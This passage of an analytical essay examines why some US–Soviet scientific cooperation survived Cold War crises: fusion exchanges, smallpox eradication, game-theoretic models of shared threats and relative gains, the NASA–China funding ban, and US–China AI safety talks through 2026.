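| Atomic energy | Renewed in June 1983 | 75% |
| Housing | Renewed by early 1984 | No figure |

The State Department also estimated that activity under the seven remaining agreements had fallen below 20 per cent of the 1979 level. That is lower than most of the figures in the table, apparently because the 1979 total included agreements that had since ended and activity kept falling after 1982.

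An agreement could remain in force with little happening under it. The State Department wrote that it had kept the structure of five agreements "while watching them atrophy". Thirteen American scientists worked on a Soviet ship in the Antarctic in 1982, saving the American ocean agency about $1.25 million, but in 1983 the ocean agreement produced only a few routine visits. A ban on high-level contacts left the environmental agreement without an American co-chairman, so officials struggled to organise even minor business.

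Medical cooperation held up better. Doctors in the two countries were following 1,648 heart patients, about a third of them Soviet, to compare treatments. The study was due to run until June 1983, and stopping it early would have wasted years of data. The US National Cancer Institute also supplied Soviet doctors with an experimental platinum drug, now called carboplatin, for a trial parallel to the American one.

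Some projects continued after their agreements lapsed. In December 1983, nineteen months after the space agreement ended, a Soviet satellite carried monkeys and four American medical devices. The two countries had planned the experiment earlier and let it go ahead. They also kept running a satellite system with Canada and France that located ships and aircraft in distress, and in October 1984 the four partners extended it.

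Other scientists cooperated through third countries. Two Soviet probes launched towards Venus and Halley's Comet in December 1984 carried three instruments built in the United States. One was included in a West German package and the other two came through Hungary, so neither superpower had to acknowledge an official joint project.

Reagan called for renewed cooperation in June 1984, and in October he signed a congressional resolution supporting a new space agreement. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and its officials named his missile defence plan as an obstacle. The two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987. A joint group on space biology soon met for six days in Moscow and confirmed plans to fly American experiments on another Soviet satellite, according to The Scientist's *U.S.-Soviet Space Talks Open*. New agreements on transportation and basic science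 followed in 1988 and 1989.

### Scientists' own boycotts

The U.S. National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy in February 1980, a month after Sakharov's exile, but let individual visits continue. Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky, a group named after three persecuted dissidents, collected pledges from several thousand scientists to stop cooperating with Soviet institutions. Philip Handler, the president of the U.S. academy, testified at a congressional hearing alongside the Soviet physicist and human rights activist Andrei Tverdokhlebov and a member of the Committee of Concerned Scientists.

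It is hard to tell how many visits the boycotts prevented, because the government was cutting the exchanges at the same time. Some scientists had also lost interest for ordinary reasons. By 1979 most American fusion researchers saw the Soviet exchange as a burden.

Some people who sympathised with the dissidents did not want a boycott. The historian Loren Graham wrote in 1978 that dissident scientists felt safer because of their links to the West. In 1983 Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner, urged American diplomats to extend the atomic energy agreement so that visiting physicists could keep raising his case. Her view deserves weight because she and her husband had the most at stake, but the visits did not free him quickly either, and he remained in Gorky until December 1986.

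### What the fusion exchange was worth

In March 1983 the Energy Department's fusion office assessed nine years of exchanges with the Soviet Union. Its report, in the Reagan Library files, gives these figures:

| Year | American trips | Soviet trips | American person-weeks | Soviet person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 36 | 14 | 68 | 44 |
| 1975 | 30 | 27 | 129 | 127 |
| 1976 | 51 | 29 | 191 | 142 |
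| 1977 | 49 | 45 | 132 | 130 |
| 1978 | 52 | 28 | 83 (estimate) | 72 (estimate) |
| 1979 | 33 | 31 | 76 (estimate) | 119 (estimate) |
| 1980–81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1982 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 42 |

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan explains the two years without exchanges, but only part of the overall decline. American officials had already decided to halve the exchange by 1980 because they expected to learn less from it. Fusion specialists from both countries could also still work together on INTOR, the joint reactor study in Vienna, which did not depend on the bilateral agreement.

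When the two sides agreed in 1981 to resume visits, they limited them to plasma theory, experiments and closely related equipment. The Americans had asked for this because in other areas of technology they had given more than they gained, and they wanted to avoid disputes about sensitive equipment. In 1982 administrative problems on the Soviet side almost disappeared, and most of the American participants who had been sceptical came back wanting to continue.

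The fusion office credited Soviet physicists with the tokamak and with important ideas for magnetic mirrors, devices that hold plasma in a straight tube by strengthening the magnetic field at the ends. But the tokamak and some of the mirror work reached American laboratories before 1974, so they show the quality of Soviet physics rather than the value of this exchange. The tandem mirror, a later design that adds a magnetic trap at each end of the tube, is a more relevant example. News that a Soviet physicist had independently invented it led the Americans to speed up work on their own machine, which was running within 18 months.

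The best evidence comes from 1982, when ten of the eleven exchanges produced specific benefits. A Soviet method of controlling an instability led the Americans to change the order of their heating experiments on one tokamak. They also used Soviet experience of gas flow to design a new mirror machine, and learned from ten years of Soviet work on compact stellarators. One Soviet group worked in an area the Americans could not enter, but showed them its laboratory notebooks and raw data.

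The exchanges cost very little. In 1982, American travel to the Soviet Union cost $34,000, while the whole American fusion programme cost $451 million. Paperwork was the greater burden. One staff member spent about a third of the year preparing documents for 11 Soviet exchanges, more effort than it took to conduct 56 exchanges with Japan.

The Americans would have lost more information than the Soviets if the visits had stopped. The Soviets could read about nearly all American fusion research in published papers, but American scientists learned almost all the details of Soviet work through visits, because Soviet papers appeared late and left out much of what others needed to repeat an experiment. Soviet physicists were also reluctant to discuss failures with people they did not know.

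The fusion office was judging a programme it wanted to keep, and it could not show what American laboratories would have discovered without the visits. But the Energy Department concluded that another exchange, on fast-breeder reactors, had favoured the Soviets. They learned American quality-control methods, while Soviet rules prevented them from sharing much of the information the Americans wanted. That exchange stopped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and never recovered.

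Cooperation in particle physics grew while the fusion exchange stood still. Soviet physicists spent 238 person-weeks in the United States in 1980, 240 in 1981 and 303 in 1982. They were building equipment for four experiments at Fermilab, near Chicago, and the Energy Department expected their contribution to save it more than $8.5 million. In February 1982 American officials were willing to discuss the year's programme but refused to sign it. The Soviets complained that they could hardly commit resources to work the United States might cancel, but they kept sending the equipment.

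### The argument over renewal in 1983

The atomic energy agreement was due to expire on 21 June 1983. No agency whose views appear in the White House file asked Reagan to end it, so officials argued mainly about the terms. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation wanted to renew it for at least five years. The State Department preferred three years with an optional two more, so that the government could review the agreement as relations changed, and proposed using the renewal to appeal for Sakharov's return to Moscow. The Defense Department made no recommendation.

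Intelligence agencies saw a chance to learn about Soviet research, but they feared that Soviet visitors would learn too much from American equipment. They recommended renewing the exchange only if it was limited to theory and data analysis. This limit would have protected the equipment but excluded the experimental work that made the particle physics exchange so valuable.

The White House science office was more hostile. It doubted that the Americans had gained as much as the Energy Department claimed, and had "no question" that the Soviets benefited greatly from access to advanced American technology. It also said that visiting groups routinely included people with KGB connections, and that the FBI was seriously concerned. Its memorandum gave no example of a technology the Soviets had obtained through the agreement, which made the warning hard to weigh against the Energy Department's detailed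 list of benefits.

John Lenczowski, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, objected to renewal on political grounds. He thought it would encourage private exchanges the government could not control and would give the Soviet regime legitimacy. He wanted tighter visa rules, ideally as a condition of renewal, but he still sent forward the papers recommending that Reagan approve it.

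Reagan agreed. On 23 June his national security adviser, William Clark, told the State Department to renew the agreement and make the appeal for Sakharov, according to the Reagan Library's copy of his letter. A group of agencies would review each exchange for sensitive technology. Clark did not impose the restriction to theory and data analysis.

### What investigators found about technology transfer

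In January 1982 Frank Carlucci, the deputy defence secretary, had publicly supported the critics, writing that Moscow exploited scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort", as the National Academies later quoted him. The panel led by Dale Corson examined this charge. All its members received secret briefings, and six saw more highly classified material.

Intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had collected about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations, and only "a small percentage" came from scientists and students. In microelectronics, Soviet buyers and agents had obtained hundreds of machines for making and testing chips, which helped them much more directly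 than a university visit usually would.

Some exchange visitors abused their position by studying subjects outside their agreed field, spending suspiciously long periods in libraries or trying to evade travel restrictions. One or two took part in clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel could not connect any of these cases to an improvement in a Soviet weapon. This does not prove that no damage occurred, because the agencies had begun to collect such information systematically only in late 1981 and could rarely trace an idea from an American laboratory to a Soviet factory.

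Intelligence officials worried most about practical know-how, which a visitor could acquire by working in a laboratory for months. The Corson panel accepted that this was a risk in a few fields. As the National Academies report explains, it recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
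- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production methods.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources controlled it equally well.

Research that met all four conditions might need to be secret or, in milder cases, subject to limits on foreign participation and government review before publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy for everything else, because controls would also slow American research. Fusion theory would have failed at least the first condition, since nobody was close to building a fusion power station.

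Three years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) took up the same question in a more sensitive field. The office, which advised Congress on technology, deliberately made no recommendation for or against cooperation. It reported that nobody had yet studied how much technology the Soviets gained specifically from joint space work. Some experts thought even exchanges of data could reveal military know-how, while others believed careful planning could prevent such leaks in a large joint project. The study could not settle the dispute, partly because so little cooperation remained to examine.

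The study was firmer about the benefits. Scientists at a workshop in May 1984 judged that earlier cooperation had produced valuable results in space medicine and in research on the Moon and Venus. They favoured small projects with clear aims, in areas where the two countries' abilities complemented each other and the instruments did not involve sensitive technology. The study also cited an estimate that official exchanges supplied about 90 per cent of the scientific and technical information the United States received from the Soviet Union.

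The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence that starting or stopping scientific cooperation changed Soviet policy. Supporters of cancellation replied that its purpose was to protest, and that continuing as normal after an outrage would be immoral. This position is coherent, but the protest did lasting damage, because "it is easier to kill cooperation than to restart it".

France, by contrast, kept up its space projects with the Soviet Union through the same crises because it valued the science and the open channel more than a symbolic protest. French officials restricted only technology with a direct military application and relied on special packaging to protect sensitive parts. France's choice shows that the interruption of Soviet–American cooperation was a political decision, not an unavoidable result of the crises. The study did not establish whether the French policy let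 more technology leak, so it cannot show that the policy was safer.

### What best predicted survival

Usefulness was a poor guide to which agreements survived. American officials thought the United States clearly benefited more than the Soviet Union from the space agreement, but Reagan let it lapse. Under the science and technology agreement, an American participant learned enough from a joint project on polymer concrete to win a contract for building bases for the MX nuclear missile, but that agreement lapsed too. Its overall value was harder to judge. Carey wrote in *Science, Technology and Superpowers* that a 1986 evaluation of it returned to the old question of whether the glass was half full or half empty.

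Once an agreement had survived, the usefulness of its projects mattered more because agencies had to choose which ones to defend. They kept the particle physics experiments and the heart study, and let the breeder reactor exchange end.

Low visibility gave joint projects some protection. The National Research Council describes the eleven agreements as turning détente into highly visible activities. That visibility also made them convenient to cancel when détente ended. Space cooperation was the most visible after the Apollo–Soyuz flight, but the instruments on the comet probes attracted little political trouble. Low visibility did not always protect a project, however. Few voters can have noticed the energy agreement or the oceanographers' exchanges, yet the agreement lapsed and the oceanographers lost nearly all their exchanges.

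An agreement's legal terms were the best predictor of whether it stayed in force. The United States did not cancel any of the eleven agreements before its term ended. The four it gave up had all come up for renewal, so Washington could end them without breaking a commitment. The atomic energy agreement came up for renewal five months after Reagan ordered officials to stop dismantling the exchanges. If it had come up a year earlier, he might have let it lapse with the others.

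An agreement was at risk when it came up for renewal, but it did not always lapse. The agreements on health, the environment and artificial hearts were also due for renewal in May and June 1982, and the Reagan administration extended all three for five years. Officials saw little risk that this work would transfer technology to the Soviet Union, and ending research on disease would have been an awkward way to punish Moscow for its conduct in Poland.

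A valid agreement did not guarantee that anyone would travel, as the oceanographers discovered, but it did make recovery easier. Fusion physicists could resume their visits in 1982 under an agreement already in force, while supporters of official space cooperation had to wait five years for a new one.

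## What protected these efforts from the rivalry

Agreements that were still in force helped joint work recover after 1979, but they do not explain why some projects met far less trouble than others. The smallpox campaign had no bilateral agreement. The table compares six cases on seven conditions that might have protected them from the rivalry. Nuclear safety is split into three cases because weapon locks, test measurements and reactor safety had so little in common. Several entries in the table are matters of judgement.

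| Condition | Smallpox | Apollo–Soyuz | Fusion | Weapon locks | Test measurement | Reactor safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Small relative gains | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tasks the partners could split | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral body to take the credit | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Low political attention | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
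| A leader's patronage | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Results each side could check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Only smallpox comes close to meeting all seven conditions. The partners could divide the work in every case. That may be necessary, but it is clearly not enough, because they could also have divided the work in projects that came to nothing, such as the plan to dock a Space Shuttle with a Salyut station.

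### Shared threats and the weakest link

Smallpox and nuclear accidents were shared threats. Spaceflight and fusion were shared opportunities, things both governments wanted but could do without.

There is only mixed evidence that cooperation against a threat lasts longer, even though the danger remains when the partners stop talking. Talks on reactor safety stopped for years after the invasion of Afghanistan, although the reactors were as dangerous as before. The fusion physicists, whose work addressed no threat, resumed their visits much sooner.

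Threats also differ in how much one country can do about them alone. Locks on American nuclear weapons reduced the risk of an unauthorised launch whatever the Soviet Union did, so the United States had reason to install them without waiting for a Soviet response. Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part.

A simple game shows how such a weakest-link good affects the choices of two countries, A and B. Suppose each must spend 3 to clear a disease from its own territory, and each gains 10 if both succeed and nothing if either fails. The first number in each box is A's net gain and the second is B's.

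| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both countries contribute, each has 7 and would drop to 0 by stopping, so this is an equilibrium. If neither contributes, each has 0, and a country that started alone would spend 3 and gain nothing, so this is also an equilibrium, although both countries would prefer the first.

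In this game, each country wants to contribute if the other does, but may doubt that the other will. If A believes that B will contribute with probability *p*, contributing is worth 10*p* − 3 to A, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.3. Evidence that B is contributing, such as vaccine deliveries or published case counts, raises *p* and can move both countries to the better equilibrium without any threat of punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance doesn't help without enforcement.

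The economist Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, worked out when eradication takes one form or the other. The calculation starts from *R*₀, the number of people whom one patient infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, each patient infects (1 − *p*)*R*₀ others. The disease dies out once that number is no more than 1, so the fraction immune must be at least:

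*p* = 1 − 1/*R*₀

For polio, with an *R*₀ of about 6, the herd immunity threshold is 83 per cent. Every country has to reach it, because 95 per cent immunity in one country cannot make up for 60 per cent in another. Surveillance and containment later let the smallpox campaign succeed with fewer vaccinations than this formula implies, but the campaign still had to stop transmission in every country.

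For some costs and benefits, Barrett found the same two equilibria as in the table above. For others, the last country with the disease would rather tolerate it than eliminate it, because that country counts only its own benefit from eradication and its neighbours' success has already reduced its risk of importing infections.

Suppose B gains only 2 from eradication instead of 10. B will not spend 3 to get it, even if A has already contributed. But the two countries together would gain 12 for a cost of 6, so A can pay B to contribute. Any payment between 1 and 7 leaves both better off than doing nothing.

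The superpowers contributed to the smallpox campaign mostly through this payment. Both had already stopped the disease at home, so neither was a weakest link. The weakest links were countries such as India and Ethiopia. India had a motive to eradicate smallpox. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) estimated that India gained about as much from eradication as the United States did, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. But India had tried to eliminate the disease on its own and failed because it lacked technical and managerial skill.

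The money should have been easy to raise. Barrett put the American saving at about $150 million a year, which has a present value of about $5 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate ($150 million ÷ 0.03). International spending on the campaign was about $100 million, so even if the United States had paid the whole bill alone, it would have got back about fifty times what it spent. CSIS puts the annual saving much lower, at $15–20 million, probably because it leaves out costs such as lost working time. Even that has a present value of $500–670 million, at least five times the bill.

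Yet Barrett calls the financing "miserly". He suggests that the United States may have held back in the hope that others would pay, or because it thought that countries sharing the benefits should share the cost. The savings were also spread so thinly across the American population that no group had much reason to lobby for them. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concluded that success was not inevitable, contrary to what theory suggests. The weakest-link model explains why neither superpower had a reason to obstruct the other, but not why the money came in 1967 rather than in 1959, when the savings were already available.

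### How much the rival gains

The weakest-link game assumes that each country cares only about its own result. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that this assumption made other scholars too hopeful. A state may turn down a profitable and perfectly honest deal because its partner would profit more and could later use the advantage against it. Grieco put this into a formula:

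*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. *U* is what the deal is worth to the state once it has taken the gap into account. With an own gain of 4 and a rival's gain of 6:

*U* = 4 − *k*(6 − 4) = 4 − 2*k*

The deal is worth making only if *k* is below 2. At *k* = 1 it is worth 2, and at *k* = 3 it is worth −2, even though the state's own gain is 4 in both cases. Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner was an old enemy, when the subject was security, and when a state could easily turn gains in one field into power in another.

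If a crisis raises *k* in the formula from 1 to 3, a deal that gains the state 4 and its rival 6 goes from worthwhile to harmful. A deal that gains them 4 and 5 remains worthwhile, though its value falls from 3 to 1. Projects with a small gap between the two sides' gains should therefore survive crises that end projects with a large gap. If the state gains at least as much as its rival, the deal is worthwhile at any level of hostility.

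Cooperation can fail even in the weakest-link game if the countries dislike each other's success strongly enough. If both contribute, each gains 7 and there is no gap, so *U* is 7. If B stops while A goes on contributing, B gets 0 and A gets −3, and B values its lead of 3 at 3*k*. Once *k* is above 7/3, or about 2.3, B prefers to stop and let A waste its money. Each country then does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

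Below that level, the concern with gaps changes nothing. This fits the general finding of *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) that relative gains matter much less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also finds that they matter less when there are more than two competitors. If one of ITER's seven members left to deny a rival a benefit, it would give the other five an advantage.

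Some of the Cold War record is consistent with Grieco's argument. The two superpowers benefited similarly from the end of smallpox, and they exchanged like for like in the joint test measurements. The exchange on fast-breeder reactors, which American officials thought favoured the Soviets, stopped in 1980 and never recovered.

The formula does not explain why the space agreement ended. American officials believed that the United States gained more from it than the Soviet Union did, so by the formula it should have been worth keeping at any value of *k*. Reagan let it lapse to protest about Poland, and the formula has no term for the value of a protest. Fusion is also hard to explain, because the Soviet government kept proposing joint projects even though its physicists had shared the tokamak with richer laboratories that soon overtook them. The government may have cared little about falling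 behind in a field so far from practical use, or it may have counted prestige as a gain.

That flexibility is a weakness, because anyone can explain any outcome afterwards by choosing a suitable *k*. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that scholars on both sides of the debate had traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller (2024) extends this objection, arguing that states worry about relative gains when their security is poor, so the worry is an effect that itself needs explaining. If *k* fell during détente because war seemed less likely, the improvement in relations did much to protect cooperation, and the small gap in gains only helped.

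### Dividing the work and checking it

Splitting a task limits what each side has to reveal. The Apollo and Soyuz engineers had to share only four sheets of drawings and could keep their factories private. The smallpox campaign was even easier to divide, since Soviet vaccine and American money could reach the same village without a Soviet and an American official ever meeting.

A division of labour works only if each side can rely on the other's work, and checking made that possible. Dutch and Canadian laboratories tested Soviet vaccine, British physicists measured the plasma temperature in the Soviet T-3 tokamak, and American and Soviet teams both placed instruments beside the same two nuclear explosions. In each case, those doing the checking could reach a conclusion without having to trust their hosts, and their findings settled a dispute.

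The Biological Weapons Convention shows what could happen without such checks. It addressed a shared threat and leaders on both sides supported it, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the start.

Weapon locks are an exception. American officials could not check whether the Soviets had installed any, but the United States gave up almost nothing by sharing the idea, so it lost little if the Soviets ignored the advice. Checking matters most when one side must give something up, or risk lives, based on what the other says.

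The checks were also narrow, which helped make them acceptable to both governments. Testing a batch of vaccine revealed nothing about the military laboratory at Zagorsk.

### Who took the credit

Some goods, such as territory in Miller's example, are fixed in amount, so one side can have more only if the other has less. Credit for a joint success is much the same, so it could cause trouble even when both countries gained from the work itself.

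Manela argues that the World Health Organization (WHO) solved this problem for smallpox by serving as a "neutral receptacle for the credit" that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. American officials had recognized the value of such an arrangement early. CSIS quotes Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, as saying in 1957 that working through the UN earned America "credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics". The arrangement had a precedent in the 1920s, when the League of Nations helped to fight a typhus epidemic in the Soviet Union, which did not join the League until 1934.

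The best evidence that a neutral setting helped comes from fusion. In 1980 and 1981, when the bilateral visits had stopped, specialists from both countries kept meeting in Vienna for the INTOR study. The subject, the governments and the crisis were the same for both, and many of the experts came from the same laboratories, so the setting probably explains why the Vienna meetings continued.

Cooperation did not always need a neutral body. The Apollo–Soyuz partners divided the credit through careful symmetry, down to the shape of the badge. Jenks calls the module between the ships "a kind of Switzerland in space". But symmetry took a great deal of negotiation, and any departure from it could be taken as an insult, whereas the WHO could simply announce a result.

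A neutral body was not enough either. The WHO adopted eradication as a goal in 1959 but underfunded the programme for seven years because its largest donor preferred to fight malaria. The WHO's neutrality also depends on how the great powers see it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, as CSIS recounts, WHO officials tried to get information from Beijing without offending it. Washington called the organisation "China-centric" and temporarily halted its funding. By 2026 the United States had left the WHO.

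### Leaders, attention and experts

Manela thinks smallpox eradication succeeded partly because it ran "largely under the radar of the top political leadership". Khrushchev's government and Johnson's each approved the effort for political reasons and then took little further interest, partly because vaccine was hard to use for political pressure. Johnson had used food aid to pressure India, but nobody could easily do the same with a campaign that had to reach every country. This neglect gave middle-ranking officials unusual freedom. David Sencer, the head of the American Communicable Disease Center, decided that protecting Americans required diverting staff and money to Bangladesh, and hardly anyone asked him about it.

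Apollo–Soyuz depended on political attention, which the smallpox programme had avoided. Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted a quick, visible result. Their summit in May 1972 gave the engineers a deadline, and Nixon's signature protected the budget from critics in Congress. But the mission was so closely identified with détente that it had no successor when détente faded.

A project that gets little attention may also have nobody to defend it, as the oceanographers found after 1979. Smallpox eradication had the same problem and was short of money until Johnson's pledge in 1965. Little else about the campaign had changed, so comparing it before and after the pledge gives good evidence that it needed a leader's support at least once. However, the malaria programme was also failing by then, which would have made smallpox eradication more attractive under any president.

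Leaders rarely thought of these projects themselves. In an influential 1992 essay, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of how a problem works, standards for judging evidence and a view of what governments should do. Haas argued that politicians turn to these experts for help with technical problems they do not understand. The experts can then shape how a government sees its interests, and if the network crosses borders, several governments may come to want the same thing.

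Much of the smallpox story fits an explanation based on networks of experts. By 1962, American public health specialists had come to favour smallpox over malaria as a target for eradication, so a proposal was ready when Johnson's staff needed a cheap act of international goodwill in 1965. Manela adds that the Soviet and American experts shared a faith in scientific progress and could agree on what a modern health service looked like, though they disagreed about almost everything else in society. Fusion had a similar network, and Velikhov took its idea to Gorbachev.

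After American experts agreed on smallpox, they waited three years for a political opening, so agreement among specialists did not by itself change policy. The Soviet government also restricted its experts, deciding who could travel and even making Mikhail Ioffe refuse a foreign prize. Experts of the kind Haas describes may also use their influence to stop cooperation. American scientists organised boycotts over Sakharov's exile because they thought the Soviet government had violated a standard of conduct they shared.

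### The American ban on NASA's work with China

A law passed in April 2011 is a useful test because it stopped cooperation even though several of the conditions were favourable. In a clause of a spending bill, Congress barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China, or with companies China owned, unless Congress specifically authorised it. Frank Wolf, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget, promoted the clause, citing Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. Congress has repeated the clause in later spending laws and added an exception for work that NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no official directly implicated in human rights violations.

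Around 2010, relations between the United States and China were much better than US–Soviet relations had been in 1972. China was one of America's largest trading partners. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao had called for talks on human spaceflight in November 2009, and the head of NASA had visited China in October 2010. A joint docking would have needed only an interface specification, and both countries could have watched the result. Leaders' support, divisible work and checkable results had been enough for Apollo–Soyuz, but a committee chairman with power over the budget blocked a Chinese–American mission despite them.

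Relative gains explain the difference better than the other conditions do. In 1972 the Soviet Union had been launching crews for eleven years and had flown a space station before the United States. By April 2011 China had launched three crewed missions, so American legislators could reasonably believe that China would learn more from cooperation than the United States would. They also had in mind the 1999 conclusion of a House committee under Christopher Cox that American satellite companies, while investigating failed Chinese launches, had passed on knowledge that could improve missiles. Supporters of cooperation replied that the ban would not hold China back, and China later built its own space station.

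Congress had intervened in much the same way during the Cold War. In a speech at the United Nations in September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint crewed landing with any other country without congressional consent. Even when a president supported a joint project, Congress could always refuse to fund it.

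Some contact has continued despite the 2011 law, which restricts bilateral work but still lets American and Chinese scientists meet at international gatherings. NASA officials turned Chinese researchers away from a 2013 conference in California, then reversed the decision after Wolf pointed out that the law did not require excluding them. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China to reduce the risk of a collision between their spacecraft at Mars. The exchange was narrow, both sides risked losing spacecraft without it, and it revealed almost nothing of military value.

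### Six cases, chosen because they succeeded

Smallpox eradication, Apollo–Soyuz and fusion research are well known because they achieved something. Studying only successes can show which conditions they shared, but not whether failed projects had them too. A fair test of whether low political attention protects cooperation, for instance, would need a list of obscure projects that failed, and few historians write about those.

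The eleven agreements of 1972–74 are a better sample, because the two governments signed them before anyone knew which would last. They also give less support to the usual explanations, low attention and scientific benefit, because an agreement's renewal date predicted its legal survival better than either did. The sample still leaves out proposals that the two governments never signed.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and six cases can show at most six of those. The smallpox effort had nearly all the advantages, so we can't tell from its success which ones it needed. CSIS credits the WHO, the self-interest of both superpowers, and the experts' freedom to work without much political interference. That is a reasonable reading, but the same facts could also support crediting the heat-stable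 vaccine or the lack of an animal host.

The cases were not fully independent either. Gorbachev supported the fusion reactor, the test measurements and the agreement on reactor safety within about three years, and Velikhov was involved in at least two of them. They may be better evidence of what one unusual Soviet leader made possible than of a general rule.

### Did cooperation only follow good relations?

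Sceptics go further and argue that nothing protected these projects. They say rivals cooperate when they are already getting on better and stop when they are not, so the joint work results from good relations and has little effect of its own.

The dates strongly support the sceptics' case. The exchange agreement of 1958 and the Soviet smallpox proposal came during Khrushchev's peaceful coexistence, the eleven agreements came during détente, and the agreements on fusion, test measurement and reactor safety came after Gorbachev took power. Détente also collapsed despite Apollo–Soyuz.

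Some of these efforts began while tensions were high. Johnson made his smallpox pledge partly to repair the damage that the Vietnam War, fought against a Soviet ally, was doing to America's reputation. The worsening conflict thus gave the United States a reason to cooperate. Artsimovich invited the British around the time of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the visit went ahead the following spring.

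The sceptics' argument is much weaker on what happened after a project had begun. The invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland hit every Soviet–American agreement at once, but the damage was uneven. Participation under the energy agreement ended, while most of the activity under the atomic energy agreement continued and its particle physics exchange grew. The general state of relations cannot account for differences that large on its own, so the projects themselves, or the terms on which the governments had set them up, must also have mattered.

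Joint work could also lead to more joint work, even where it had no visible effect on the wider rivalry. Soviet and American weapon scientists met at the test sites in 1988, when their countries were still aiming nuclear warheads at each other. Better relations made their later programme on warhead security possible, but the scientists already knew each other from the earlier work.

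## American–Chinese contacts on AI safety since 2023

Soviet and American weapon scientists got to know each other by measuring two nuclear explosions together. American and Chinese AI researchers have met regularly since 2023, but their governments have not yet given them a comparable task. Their meetings are about AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and hard to misuse. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies in both countries are competing to build.

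### Official talks before 2026

On 1 November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not commit the signatories to any particular project or date. China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed the next day to work with companies on testing new models.

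Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and also complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Since October 2022 the United States had limited exports to China of the advanced chips needed to train large models. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over these controls.

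The two sides issued no joint statement after the Geneva talks and held no second round while Biden was in office. The talks probably stalled because China's main demand was something the United States refused to trade. The negotiators of the 1958 exchange agreement also had different aims, but each side could give the other some of what it wanted.

The two governments found it easier to agree on narrower statements. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and neither government had to stop anything it admitted to doing. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris and the United States refused.

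### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They evidently reached some understanding on AI as well, because in July the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI (李, 2026, *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识*).

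The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had concentrated on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

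Putting AI under the trade talks assigned it to senior negotiators who were already meeting often, but also tied it to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. The scientific agreements of 1972–74 had terms of several years, which protected some of them when relations worsened. Neither government has announced a fixed term for the AI dialogue.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in a few words:

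| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
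| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

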